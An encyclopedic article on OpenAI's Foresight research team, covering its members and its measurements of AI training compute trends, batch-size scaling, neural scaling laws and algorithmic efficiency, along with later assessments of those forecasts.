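# OpenAI's Foresight Team: Its Origins, Members, Aims and End

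## How the team began and what it was for

The Foresight team was a small research group at OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, from around 2018 to 2020. Its members measured how quickly the inputs to AI progress were growing and studied how AI systems improve as they get larger. Danny Hernandez, a researcher on the team, spoke for it publicly. *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) gives the fullest account of the group. It is a podcast interview of more than two hours for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization.

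Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and stepped down in 2018, according to Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*. The lab's goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In a video about Microsoft's $1 billion investment in the lab, quoted by Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman described AGI as broad AI that can do many tasks at a superhuman level. OpenAI began as a non-profit and in 2019 added a commercial arm, OpenAI LP, which caps investors' returns and gives further profits to the non-profit.

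### Basic terms

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers by repeated small corrections until the network's outputs fit a body of data, and the complete process is called a training run. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a system or to use it afterwards. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training runs use so many FLOPs that researchers often count them in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

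Doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. A quantity with a doubling time of T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over t years, so a two-year doubling time gives an eightfold rise in six years and roughly a thousandfold rise in twenty. Moore's law was originally an observation about the number of transistors on a chip. *AI and Efficiency*, a 2020 OpenAI post by Hernandez and his colleague Tom Brown, uses the name for the long-run doubling of computation per dollar about every two years.

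The same post depends on the idea of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. In a classic problem such as sorting, the length of the list measures how hard the task is, and a better method takes less work. Machine learning has no such clear measure of difficulty, so Hernandez and Brown fixed the performance level at that of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and asked how much compute later designs needed to match it. AlexNet was a natural starting point because it had beaten systems that experts assembled by hand, by 10 or 15 percentage points of accuracy as Hernandez roughly recalls. He also credits it with setting off the investment that followed.

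### From Twitch to OpenAI

Hernandez came to AI from Twitch, a video-game streaming site. He started there as an analyst, led the mobile team for a while, managed engineers and became a data scientist, using data on what users did to advise the company on what to do next. Two books changed how he worked there: Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* and *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner. When product managers expected a new feature to raise revenue by 10 percent, he had long wanted to know what probability they put on it, and he felt the books gave him permission to ask.

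He then built a course in calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 80 percent likely, about 80 percent of them happen. In training, people predict something already on record, see the answer at once and try again. Hernandez estimated that most of them become calibrated in two or three hours. Such courses usually use trivia, which he thinks appeals only to people who already like the idea of forecasting. He instead used the numbers from Twitch's history that he thought every employee should know. The course took him a day to make. Within a day, perhaps a hundred of the company's roughly one thousand staff had tried it, and 97 percent said they would recommend it to a colleague.

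Approval is weaker evidence than accuracy, and Hernandez did not compare colleagues' forecasts before and after the training. He claimed that it took colleagues from no interest in forecasting to some comfort with it, and that it led people to listen to the good forecasters. He also wanted someone to study whether people who are calibrated on one subject are also calibrated on others, since almost all the existing research used trivia.

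The training led to consulting work for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization that wanted its staff to be well calibrated. Hernandez advised on its course and helped program officers add forecasts to their grants for the first time. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in forecasting AI, and people there thought someone with his skills could have a large impact working on it. He was easy to persuade because Brown, a friend, had already talked him into taking online courses and reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Hernandez had also considered spreading forecasting through companies in general, but he thought that would be "a long, slow thing".

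OpenAI never wrote a job description for him. He met someone at the lab, whom he doesn't name, and they talked more and more often until that person became his manager. His first project was *AI and Compute*, a 2018 study of training runs that he wrote with Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI. He had therefore joined by 2018.

Hernandez chose to work at a lab because of its experts. He forecasts by first understanding each expert's position well enough to state it in terms the expert accepts, then giving each position some weight in an overall estimate. Busy researchers have little time to explain their positions to outsiders, and a forecaster needs competence in the field to ask questions good enough to earn their attention. Inside a lab, Hernandez could build that competence while questioning the researchers.

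A lab's staff are hardly a neutral sample, though. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them bet it would come within 15 years, while the wider field still debated whether it was possible at all. Hernandez's partial remedy was to consider the opposing case as well. He thought the best argument for slow progress was that researchers mostly measured progress on problems other than the most important ones. He advised people to keep both this view and the more compute-centered one in mind, and to ask how much each new piece of evidence supported either.

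### Why Foresight measured the past

Hernandez told Koehler that the team tried to understand the science underlying machine learning and the field's large-scale trends. Most machine-learning researchers try to get the best score on some test. He considered this a fine thing for a field to do, since scores are measurable and economically useful, but it produces less understanding. The members of his team were mostly former physicists, and "physicists just want to understand things." He hoped the results would help researchers choose what to study, inform policymakers and industry, and reach people deciding whether to work on AI. The team therefore published blog posts for a general audience as well as technical papers.

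He thought the public argument about AI badly needed this. Some people called AI the most important technology in the world and talked about what it might do in the future. Others wanted to discuss only what it could do now and regarded speculation as unscientific. The two groups talked past each other, and a non-expert had no good way to judge between them. A measurement at least describes the present in terms both groups can accept, and it can sometimes be extrapolated into the future.

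Koehler pointed out that a team with this name might be expected to make forecasts, yet much of its output was "somewhat backward looking". Hernandez defended this approach in the interview, arguing that extending an established line or curve is one of the most reliable ways to forecast, as long as one has some intuition for what would stop it. He said most people also find this kind of forecast easier to accept than one from a panel of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), although he found such panels persuasive.

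Moore's law was his model case. He said that someone in the 1960s who knew it would continue was ready to predict the internet and the smartphone. He and Brown made a similar point with numbers in their post. Integrated circuits had 64 transistors when Gordon Moore described the trend in 1965, and an iPhone 11 has 8.5 billion. That is 27 doublings, which at two years each take 54 years, ending in 2019, when the phone came out.

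Koehler doubted that a forecaster could have predicted the internet from cheaper computation alone. Hernandez replied that people at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had seen the trend and correctly worked out what it meant. He acknowledged that they had put no probabilities on it. Successful extrapolations are also easier to remember than failed ones. Moore's law had itself become less certain by 2020. Hernandez noted that ordinary processors had stopped getting cheaper at the old rate sometime after 2000, and he could not say whether that rate would return. He later considered what would stop the trends behind AI progress in Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023). He called it a safe bet that hardware and algorithms would keep improving at their current rates for perhaps ten or twenty years, but he expected growth in spending to taper off at some point, because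 training the largest models would soon cost tens of billions of dollars.

Forecasting also helped him decide what to measure. When a question seemed intractable, such as what transformative AI would do, he made a forecast anyway, asked himself where it came from, and then looked for the most informative thing he could find out. A company can measure profit from its revenue and costs, but he found AI progress "one of the fuzzier things" he had ever tried to measure. Few of the forecasts appeared in the published work. In *AI and Efficiency*, Hernandez and Brown decline to speculate on how far their trend will continue. They explain that a credible forecast takes substantial work and that they would rather leave it out than do it badly.

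Readers can still act on a measurement that comes without a forecast if they know their own "decision boundary", Hernandez's term for how likely an event must be before they would act differently. Arguments about an uncertain event usually get stuck on its probability, so Hernandez suggested first settling which actions make sense at a 1, 5 or 20 percent chance. For AI, he imagined a system that could do the work of a scientist like Einstein or Turing, or help produce more such scientists. He asked whether a 1 percent chance of that within ten years would be enough to make someone want to work on AI, or whether it would take 10 percent. He said people can make quick progress on this by introspection because they set the threshold themselves.

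Koehler objected that the threshold is only partly up to the people making the decision. For example, the right threshold for a pandemic policy depends on what the policy costs, which may be just as uncertain as the pandemic. Hernandez agreed that such questions remain. The method works best where the threshold is far from any plausible estimate, because a rough trend is then enough to decide. For example, someone who would change careers for a 1 percent chance doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 15 or 30 percent.

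### Among the safety and policy teams

Koehler introduced Foresight as one of OpenAI's safety teams, and Hernandez described several others. Paul Christiano led Reflection, which worked on getting AI systems to learn well from human feedback and, in the long run, to do what people really want. The Clarity team tried to make the inner workings of neural networks understandable. It had just released Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons respond to in several well-known models. Another team studied safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage. A cleaning robot, for example, must learn without ever breaking a vase. Hernandez felt closest to Clarity because of its concern with rigor. Koehler suggested that Clarity studied the systems and Foresight studied the field, and Hernandez agreed, adding that Foresight looked at where the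 field was going.

Hernandez justified measuring the field as safety work by saying that better prediction "puts you into a safer space and a more capable space". He did not think safety and capability could be cleanly separated, and preferred to ask how much effort a lab puts into each. This position leaves the team open to the objection that a finding that helps a careful lab prepare for more powerful systems can also help any lab build them.

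Foresight also supported OpenAI's policy team. Jack Clark, the head of policy, had been arguing that governments should measure AI progress because doing so would give them better information, the skill to use it and useful connections in industry. Foresight supplied examples of how they could do this. Hernandez hoped that officials would begin tracking some of these things themselves, while the lab did the studies that needed more expertise than a government was likely to have. The team also answered the policy staff's technical questions. Clark and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had both testified before congressional committees, which gave the work a route to legislators. *AI and Efficiency* includes one concrete recommendation drawn from the earlier compute study, that governments should pay for more computing power for universities so that academics can check and extend industry's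 work.

### Members and leadership

In May 2020 Hernandez said the team had three physicists, two theoretical and one experimental. He named only the experimentalist, Tom Henighan, who had got excited about applying to OpenAI because of an 80,000 Hours podcast. Henighan was a research engineer who built tools that let a team run many experiments quickly, and Hernandez said the team badly needed more people like that. Hernandez himself came from data science, so the team apparently had at least four members.

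Henighan's career fits this account, although his biographies don't use the name Foresight. On his personal website, *Tom Henighan*, he lists a Stanford doctorate on the motion of atoms in solids and summarizes his OpenAI research as work on scaling, or how models improve with size. The Org's career profile, *Tom Henighan*, lists him on OpenAI's "Safety Team" from July 2019 to January 2021.

The two theorists were probably Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Both trained as theoretical physicists, and both were main authors on the two scaling papers that Hernandez credited to the team. This is an inference, and it is less certain for Kaplan because he was also a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Brown wrote the efficiency study with Hernandez, but Hernandez never says which team Brown belonged to.

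The evidence suggests that Hernandez did not lead Foresight, though people sometimes say he did. Koehler and colleagues call him a research scientist on the team, and he mentions having a manager. Three years later, Clearer Thinking introduced him as an early researcher at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which several of his colleagues had founded. It credited him with particular measurements but not with a leadership role.

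McCandlish is a better candidate. According to The Org's *Sam McCandlish*, he was a research lead who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and "built a team to study the science and scaling of ML". That is very close to how Hernandez described Foresight, and Hernandez said in 2023 that "Jared and Sam" had led the original scaling laws paper. Amodei, who was more senior than any of them, led several teams working on long-term safety as vice president of research, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*, which does not name the teams. The most likely arrangement is that McCandlish ran Foresight somewhere under Amodei, and that Hernandez became its best-known member because he explained its work in public.

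It is also unclear when the team got its name. Hernandez and Brown used it in 2020 at the end of OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, where they invited readers to apply to the "Foresight or Policy team", and Hernandez used it in his interview the same year. By then he counted a 2018 paper among the team's work. The group may already have been called Foresight in 2018, or he may have been applying a newer name to older research.

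## Measuring the growth of training compute, 2018 to 2019

On 16 May 2018, Amodei and Hernandez published the results of Hernandez's first project at OpenAI in a blog post, *AI and compute*. The post is built around a graph of the compute used to train 15 well-known AI systems. AlexNet, from 2012, is at the bottom left, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is near the top right. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

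### Why they counted compute per training run

Amodei and Hernandez named three things that drive AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. They measured compute because it was by far the easiest of the three to quantify. They chose compute per training run because they thought it was the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The speed of a single chip and the capacity of the biggest data center are poor guides to any particular AI system. A large data center, for example, can run thousands of small jobs that nobody knows how to combine into one big one.

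They included only systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail to make an estimate. The graph therefore shows the heaviest users of compute, and they noted that important work was still being done with much less. Their appendix lists several examples, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero needed.

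### Two ways to estimate a training run

The better method is to count the operations. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times. Processing one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, and each pair is two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to correct the network's numbers, and this brings the total to three times the cost of the forward pass alone:

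1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10^17, presumably from less rounded inputs, which is 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

Where a paper left out the details needed for counting, Amodei and Hernandez worked from the hardware. They multiplied the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, meaning the share of peak speed that a chip actually achieves. From their own experience they usually put this at 33 percent for GPUs, the graphics chips on which most researchers train neural networks, and 17 percent for ordinary processors. AlexNet's creators had reported five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak of 0.00158 petaflops a second:

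2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI's rounding makes this 0.0058, within about 7 percent of the count. The appendix works four other systems both ways.

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
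| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

The largest disagreement is a factor of 1.4, well within the factor of 2 to 3 that "AI and Compute" aimed for. Most of its estimates were also checked with the people who had built the systems. Some are less certain than the table suggests. For Google's translation system, the known training time was for a research version, but the estimate was meant to cover the production version. That version used 100 to 1,000 times more data but went through it once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times as much training. "AI and Compute" therefore multiplies the research figure by about 32, the geometric mean of that range.

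### From 300,000-fold to 3.4 months

A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings. At 3.4 months each, these take 62 months, almost exactly the time between AlexNet in autumn 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. OpenAI calculated that doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold rise.

Errors in the individual estimates have a fairly small effect on the doubling time. If the figure for AlphaGo Zero were wrong by a factor of three, the total of 18 doublings would change by 1.6, and the doubling time would still be between about 3.1 and 3.7 months. Later researchers found that the choice of systems and end date creates much more uncertainty.

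OpenAI also corrected the post after publication, changing the doubling time from 3.5 to 3.4 months and the Moore's law doubling period from 18 months to two years. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which appeared a day after the original post, gives the earlier figures, along with the 12-fold rise that an 18-month doubling period would have produced. The first change only fixed the rounding, since the caption under the graph already gave the fitted value as 3.43 months. The second made the contrast with Moore's law somewhat starker but didn't affect the measurement.

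Better chips explain only part of the growth. Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results on the graph used one to eight GPUs, and AlexNet ran on something like an upgraded gaming computer. Over the next two years, the large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs, and then new training methods and Google's specialized chips raised the limit again. Hernandez later told Koehler and colleagues that compute could grow faster than the research workforce because training a PhD takes years, while the world already had plenty of chips in use for other things.

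### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019 OpenAI extended the graph back to 1959, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. Across about ten older systems, compute had doubled roughly every two years, in line with Moore's law. The 3.4-month doubling time began only around 2012. The booms and busts in AI funding hardly show up in the older data, but the analysis covers only systems that learn. It therefore leaves out expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted much of the money in those decades.

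The older estimates are much rougher. Papers often omitted hardware details, so where possible the team rebuilt the models in code and counted their operations. Even then, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude. This is accurate enough for the main finding. Doubling every two years from 1959 to 2012 gives about 26 doublings. A tenfold error at one end would add or remove 3.3 doublings, putting the doubling time between 1.8 and 2.3 years, still far longer than 3.4 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) later reported a similar doubling time of 21 months for 1952 to 2010, based on 19 systems.

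Sevilla and colleagues credit the addendum to Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, without Amodei or Hernandez. Koehler and colleagues credit all six people with a single combined work dated 2019. The shorter byline is probably right for the addendum. Sastry is listed first, which suggests that he did most of the work, but who did what is otherwise unknown. Sastry and Clark worked on policy, and Sutskever, another of the lab's co-founders, had helped create AlexNet. Clark was involved from the start, since Amodei and Hernandez thanked him for his help with the 2018 post. By 2019, people from research, policy and the lab's leadership had all contributed to the measurement.

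### What OpenAI wanted governments to do

In the addendum, OpenAI called for more public support of academic AI research because some kinds of research needed more compute and were becoming more expensive. It had already made this case in testimony to Congress in 2019, and Hernandez and Brown repeated the call in 2020. OpenAI had also written to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, on 10 June 2019, after NIST asked for comments on AI standards. In that letter, OpenAI (2019) backed standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems, along with measurement and benchmarking. According to the addendum, OpenAI also used the letter to call for dedicated computing clusters where academia and industry could test the safety of AI systems together.

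Hernandez wanted academics to have compute too. He compared it to particle accelerators, which he thought it would be "weird" to have entirely in private hands. He worried that academic and industrial researchers would end up studying different things and be unable to check each other's work. He was more confident about this recommendation than about anything the graph implied for the future of AI.

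I think the case holds for checking the largest systems, which nobody can do without a lot of compute.

 It is weaker for research in general, since the 2018 appendix shows how much people had achieved with very little.

### How long could the trend last?

Amodei and Hernandez expected cost and physical limits to end the trend eventually, but they thought it could continue until then. The hardware used for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural-network compute to run trained models, and could move some of those chips to training.

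Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when the money would run out. At a 3.5-month doubling time, compute grows tenfold in just under a year. The price of a unit of compute was falling much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, so Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and considered two ceilings:

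- A technology company might spend $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. That is 2,000 times the starting cost, and the trend would reach it in about 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project. The trend would get there in five to six years.

If new hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, growth could continue for another three or four years, so Carey arrived at an overall limit of 3.5 to 10 years. His formula mistakenly treats the number of years per tenfold rise as the number of tenfold rises per year. Correcting this brings the two ceilings forward by three to six months but does not change his conclusion.

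Carey also pointed out that, before it stopped, the trend would pass the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. On a middling estimate of the brain's computing power, that is about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would pass in 3.5 years. Whether that much compute would produce anything like an adult's intelligence depended on having an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person does, and nobody had one.

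Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that many people were wrong to take the graph as a sign that very capable AI would come sooner. They had already seen the progress of the previous few years, so if it had taken far more compute than they realized, each increase in compute must have produced less progress than they thought. As a rough example, someone who assumed compute had grown sevenfold would have credited the progress to 2.8 doublings. The true number was 18, so each doubling had produced less than a sixth as much progress as that person assumed. And if compute couldn't keep growing so fast, progress would soon slow down. Garfinkel noted that people usually treat soaring spending on drug research as bad news about future discoveries.

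The main objection to this argument is that AI might become much more useful once it has some particular amount of compute, in which case getting there sooner matters more than the average return along the way. Hernandez, who had commented on a draft of Garfinkel's post, used this idea in 2020 when he suggested that a human brain is mostly a chimpanzee brain with about four times the compute, though he acknowledged that people dispute this. The graph had moved him only modestly towards expecting faster progress, and he agreed that progress would probably slow if compute had been driving it and the trend ended.

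### Later estimates

The largest training runs grew much more slowly after the post. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found that the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years.

In *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022), Lohn and Musser of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, showed that the old rate of growth had to end because training one model would have cost more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of compute had halved every two years, this would have happened by May 2027. They thought a slowdown had probably begun, and advised the government to invest in skilled people as well as in compute.

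Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. That is growth of about 4.3 times a year, while OpenAI's rate implies more than tenfold growth. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to the years between AlexNet and AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so Amodei and Hernandez's estimate was about right for the period they studied.

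The change after 2017 may mean that growth slowed. Sevilla and colleagues favor another explanation, that a separate group of very large systems appeared in late 2015, when companies with big budgets began to train models such as AlphaGo. If so, OpenAI's trend line is too steep because it starts with ordinary systems and ends with very large ones. They say they first sorted systems into the two groups by intuition, and they are not confident in the distinction.

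The newest figures are close to their estimate. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90 percent interval of four to six times a year. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and cheaper computation would explain roughly the rest of the growth. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, which could slow the trend unless developers add chips faster.

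### What the 2018 forecast got right

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that the trend could continue for "several more years" given enough economic incentive, and warned against being confident that it would stop in the short term. They attached no probability to this, so it is hard to score. If it is read as a forecast that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months, it failed almost at once. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, which is close to Carey's figure for simulating 18 years of a human brain. The 2018 trend would have reached Grok 4's level of compute in early 2021, but Grok 4 came out in July 2025.

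Brockman had been much less careful. Carey quotes him telling a House committee in 2018 that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years using only proven hardware. At that rate, training compute would have risen another 200,000-fold by 2023, to more than sixty times the amount used for Grok 4.

The more general expectation was much more accurate. Training compute has kept growing exponentially, far faster than Moore's law, because companies found it worth paying for many more chips, as Amodei and Hernandez had argued they would. Carey's upper limits also held, since he had said the trend might stop sooner.

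Garfinkel was right that growth in compute would slow, but progress in AI did not slow with it. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose by 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Compute alone can't explain that acceleration, because compute grew no faster than before.

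## Studying scale and algorithmic efficiency, 2018 to 2020

Amodei and Hernandez had attributed most of the growth in training compute to researchers using more chips at once. But researchers had no good way to predict how many chips a training run could use, and mostly found out by trying. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) proposed a measurement that predicts this number in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. They explained it for general readers in OpenAI's blog post *How AI training scales* (14 December 2018), which Hernandez later listed among the team's work.

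### How many computers can share a training run

A computer trains a network on batches of examples. For each example, it calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the network's numbers to reduce the error. It averages the gradients over the batch and then changes the numbers once. Machines can split a batch between them, so a larger batch lets more machines work at once. But a larger batch only helps if the extra examples make the average more accurate.

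The gradient noise scale estimates when they stop helping. Its simple formula is:

noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the true gradient, averaged over all the data, and |G|² is its squared length. Σ describes how much the gradients of single examples vary, and tr(Σ) sums that variance over all the network's parameters. Averaging over B examples divides the variance by B. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the noise in the average is therefore as large as the gradient.

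McCandlish and colleagues calculated that one step with batch size B makes 1/(1 + noise scale/B) of the maximum possible progress. With a noise scale of 1,000, a batch of 100 makes 9 percent of that progress, a batch of 1,000 makes 50 percent and a batch of 10,000 makes 91 percent. The first tenfold increase is worthwhile, but the second mostly wastes compute, since each step uses ten times as much for less than twice the progress. The simple formula for the noise scale assumes that the error has the same curvature in every direction. They called this assumption unrealistic, but in practice the result was usually within a small constant factor of the full version.

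Harder tasks have larger noise scales because their examples have less in common. If nearly every example pushes the network the same way, a few are enough to find the direction. An image classifier first learns edges and textures, which appear in most pictures. It learns whole objects such as cats and dogs later, and can then use many more pictures at once. This is why the noise scale typically rose tenfold or more during a training run. The best batch size for the full five-a-side version of Dota 2, a complex video game, was more than 10,000 times the best size for Pong.

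To test the prediction, McCandlish and colleagues trained systems at many batch sizes, retuning the step size each time. The largest useful batch ranged from about 20 examples, for a network that learned to compress and reconstruct pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million for Dota 2. The noise scale predicted it to within roughly a factor of ten. The Dota 2 result is the least certain, because a full test was too expensive and they used the batch size of OpenAI's Dota team as a lower limit.

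The finding suggested that limits to parallel training would not soon stop the growth in compute, since harder tasks and better models could use more machines. The team may well have got its name later than the blog post, which ends by inviting people who want to study the "Science of AI" to apply and does not mention a Foresight team. The post does, however, describe OpenAI's analyses as a way "to give us foresight on what the future of AI holds".

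### What a larger model gains

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much language models improve with more compute. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the web. They measured error by the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

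When data and training time are plentiful, the loss L follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Making the model ten times larger lowers the loss by about 16 percent (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84). Doubling the size lowers it by 5 percent, and halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. These gains were small but very regular. The network's design mattered much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. They saw no sign of the trend flattening at the largest sizes they tried, though they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

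They also advised labs to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. Under their formula, a lab with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should instead grow equally, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that later researchers traced the error to the small size of the 2020 models, the parameters left out of the count and an unsuitable training schedule.

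For this paper, Henighan ran the comparisons with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. Brown helped build the transformer code, and Amodei advised throughout. Hernandez saw that the method could also be used to measure progress in algorithms. A researcher could train an old design at several sizes, extend the trend line and estimate how much compute it would need to match a new one, even if nobody could afford to run the old design at full size.

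### How much less compute AlexNet's accuracy needs

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the paper behind *AI and Efficiency*, Hernandez and Brown took a more direct approach by comparing the compute needed to reach AlexNet's level of accuracy. They held accuracy fixed because a new record may come from a bigger model rather than a better idea. Hernandez led the research, and Brown worked with him on the first experiments, the scope and the debugging.

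AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, was 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy. This means that the right label was among the network's five best guesses 79.1 percent of the time. Hernandez and Brown took public code for later networks, trained each one from scratch and noted how many passes through the 1.28 million training images it needed to match AlexNet. For EfficientNet, the most efficient network, they got the number from its creators. They then multiplied the passes by the number of images and the operations per image. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion:

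(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

| Network | Year | Passes | Billion operations per image | Total (teraflop/s-days) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.069 | 44 |

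A teraflop/s-day is a thousandth of a petaflop/s-day. The 2018 study had put AlexNet at 5.4 teraflop/s-days. The lower figure here apparently comes from counting each multiply-and-add pair as one operation. The difference does not affect the ratios.

The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law alone would have made the same training 11 times cheaper over the seven years, so better algorithms had reduced the cost more than better hardware had. Most of the researchers Hernandez and Brown asked were surprised by the size of the gain.

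The exact figure depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent after 62 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also replaced the standard training recipe's abrupt changes in step size with smooth ones for every network except AlexNet. This often improved measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. They saw no meaningful effect on final accuracy and considered the new schedule a fairer test of early learning.

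They did not isolate the causes of the gain, but they credited several ideas:

- sparser connections within the network
- batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range
- residual connections, which let signals skip layers
- automated searches for better designs
- choosing a suitable size for the task.

The last of these can account for a fair amount of the gain in efficiency. Shrinking ResNet-50, a large 2015 network, to a size better suited to reaching AlexNet's accuracy made it 2.1 times more efficient.

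### Other tasks and the study's limits

Progress was faster on the other tasks that Hernandez and Brown examined. In English-to-French translation, the transformer matched Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, with 61 times less compute three years later, and matched Google's 2016 system with 9 times less one year later. About a year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero played Go equally well with an eighth of the compute. OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, with a fifth of the original compute. This came two months after the original beat the world champions, according to the paper, or three months after, according to OpenAI's blog post.

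The Go and Dota 2 results are weak evidence about the whole field because each covers a short period and comes mostly from one research group repeating its own work. In Dota 2, some of the original computation was needed because the game's makers changed it about every two weeks during the ten months of training.

Hernandez and Brown also noted that they had few measurements, all from tasks that had attracted a lot of investment and where researchers agreed that progress had been large. The same techniques might help much less with some kinds of reasoning. They counted only the compute used in the final training run, which left out the great deal of compute that an automated search for a better design can use beforehand, as well as the compute saved by improvements that make a network easier to tune.

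They did find a precedent for steady gains over a longer period. Measured on the same hardware, commercial programs for mixed-integer optimization, which is used for problems such as scheduling, had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. They pointed out that the test's designer headed a company that sold such software, so he had a reason to want it to show large gains.

### Effective compute and the 25-fold floor

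In his May 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez gave the efficiency gain as 25-fold. He was using the same period as the earlier compute study, a period that ended before EfficientNet came out. ShuffleNet v2, which held the efficiency record in 2018, was 25 times as efficient as AlexNet.

He and Brown combined the two results into one estimate. The largest training runs used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, and each unit of compute achieved as much as 25 units had before:

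300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

Hernandez and Brown called this the growth in effective compute. This was an estimate of how much more compute researchers in 2018 would have needed if they had scaled up the models of 2012 with more parameters, more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that". They described this part of their paper as more speculative than the rest.

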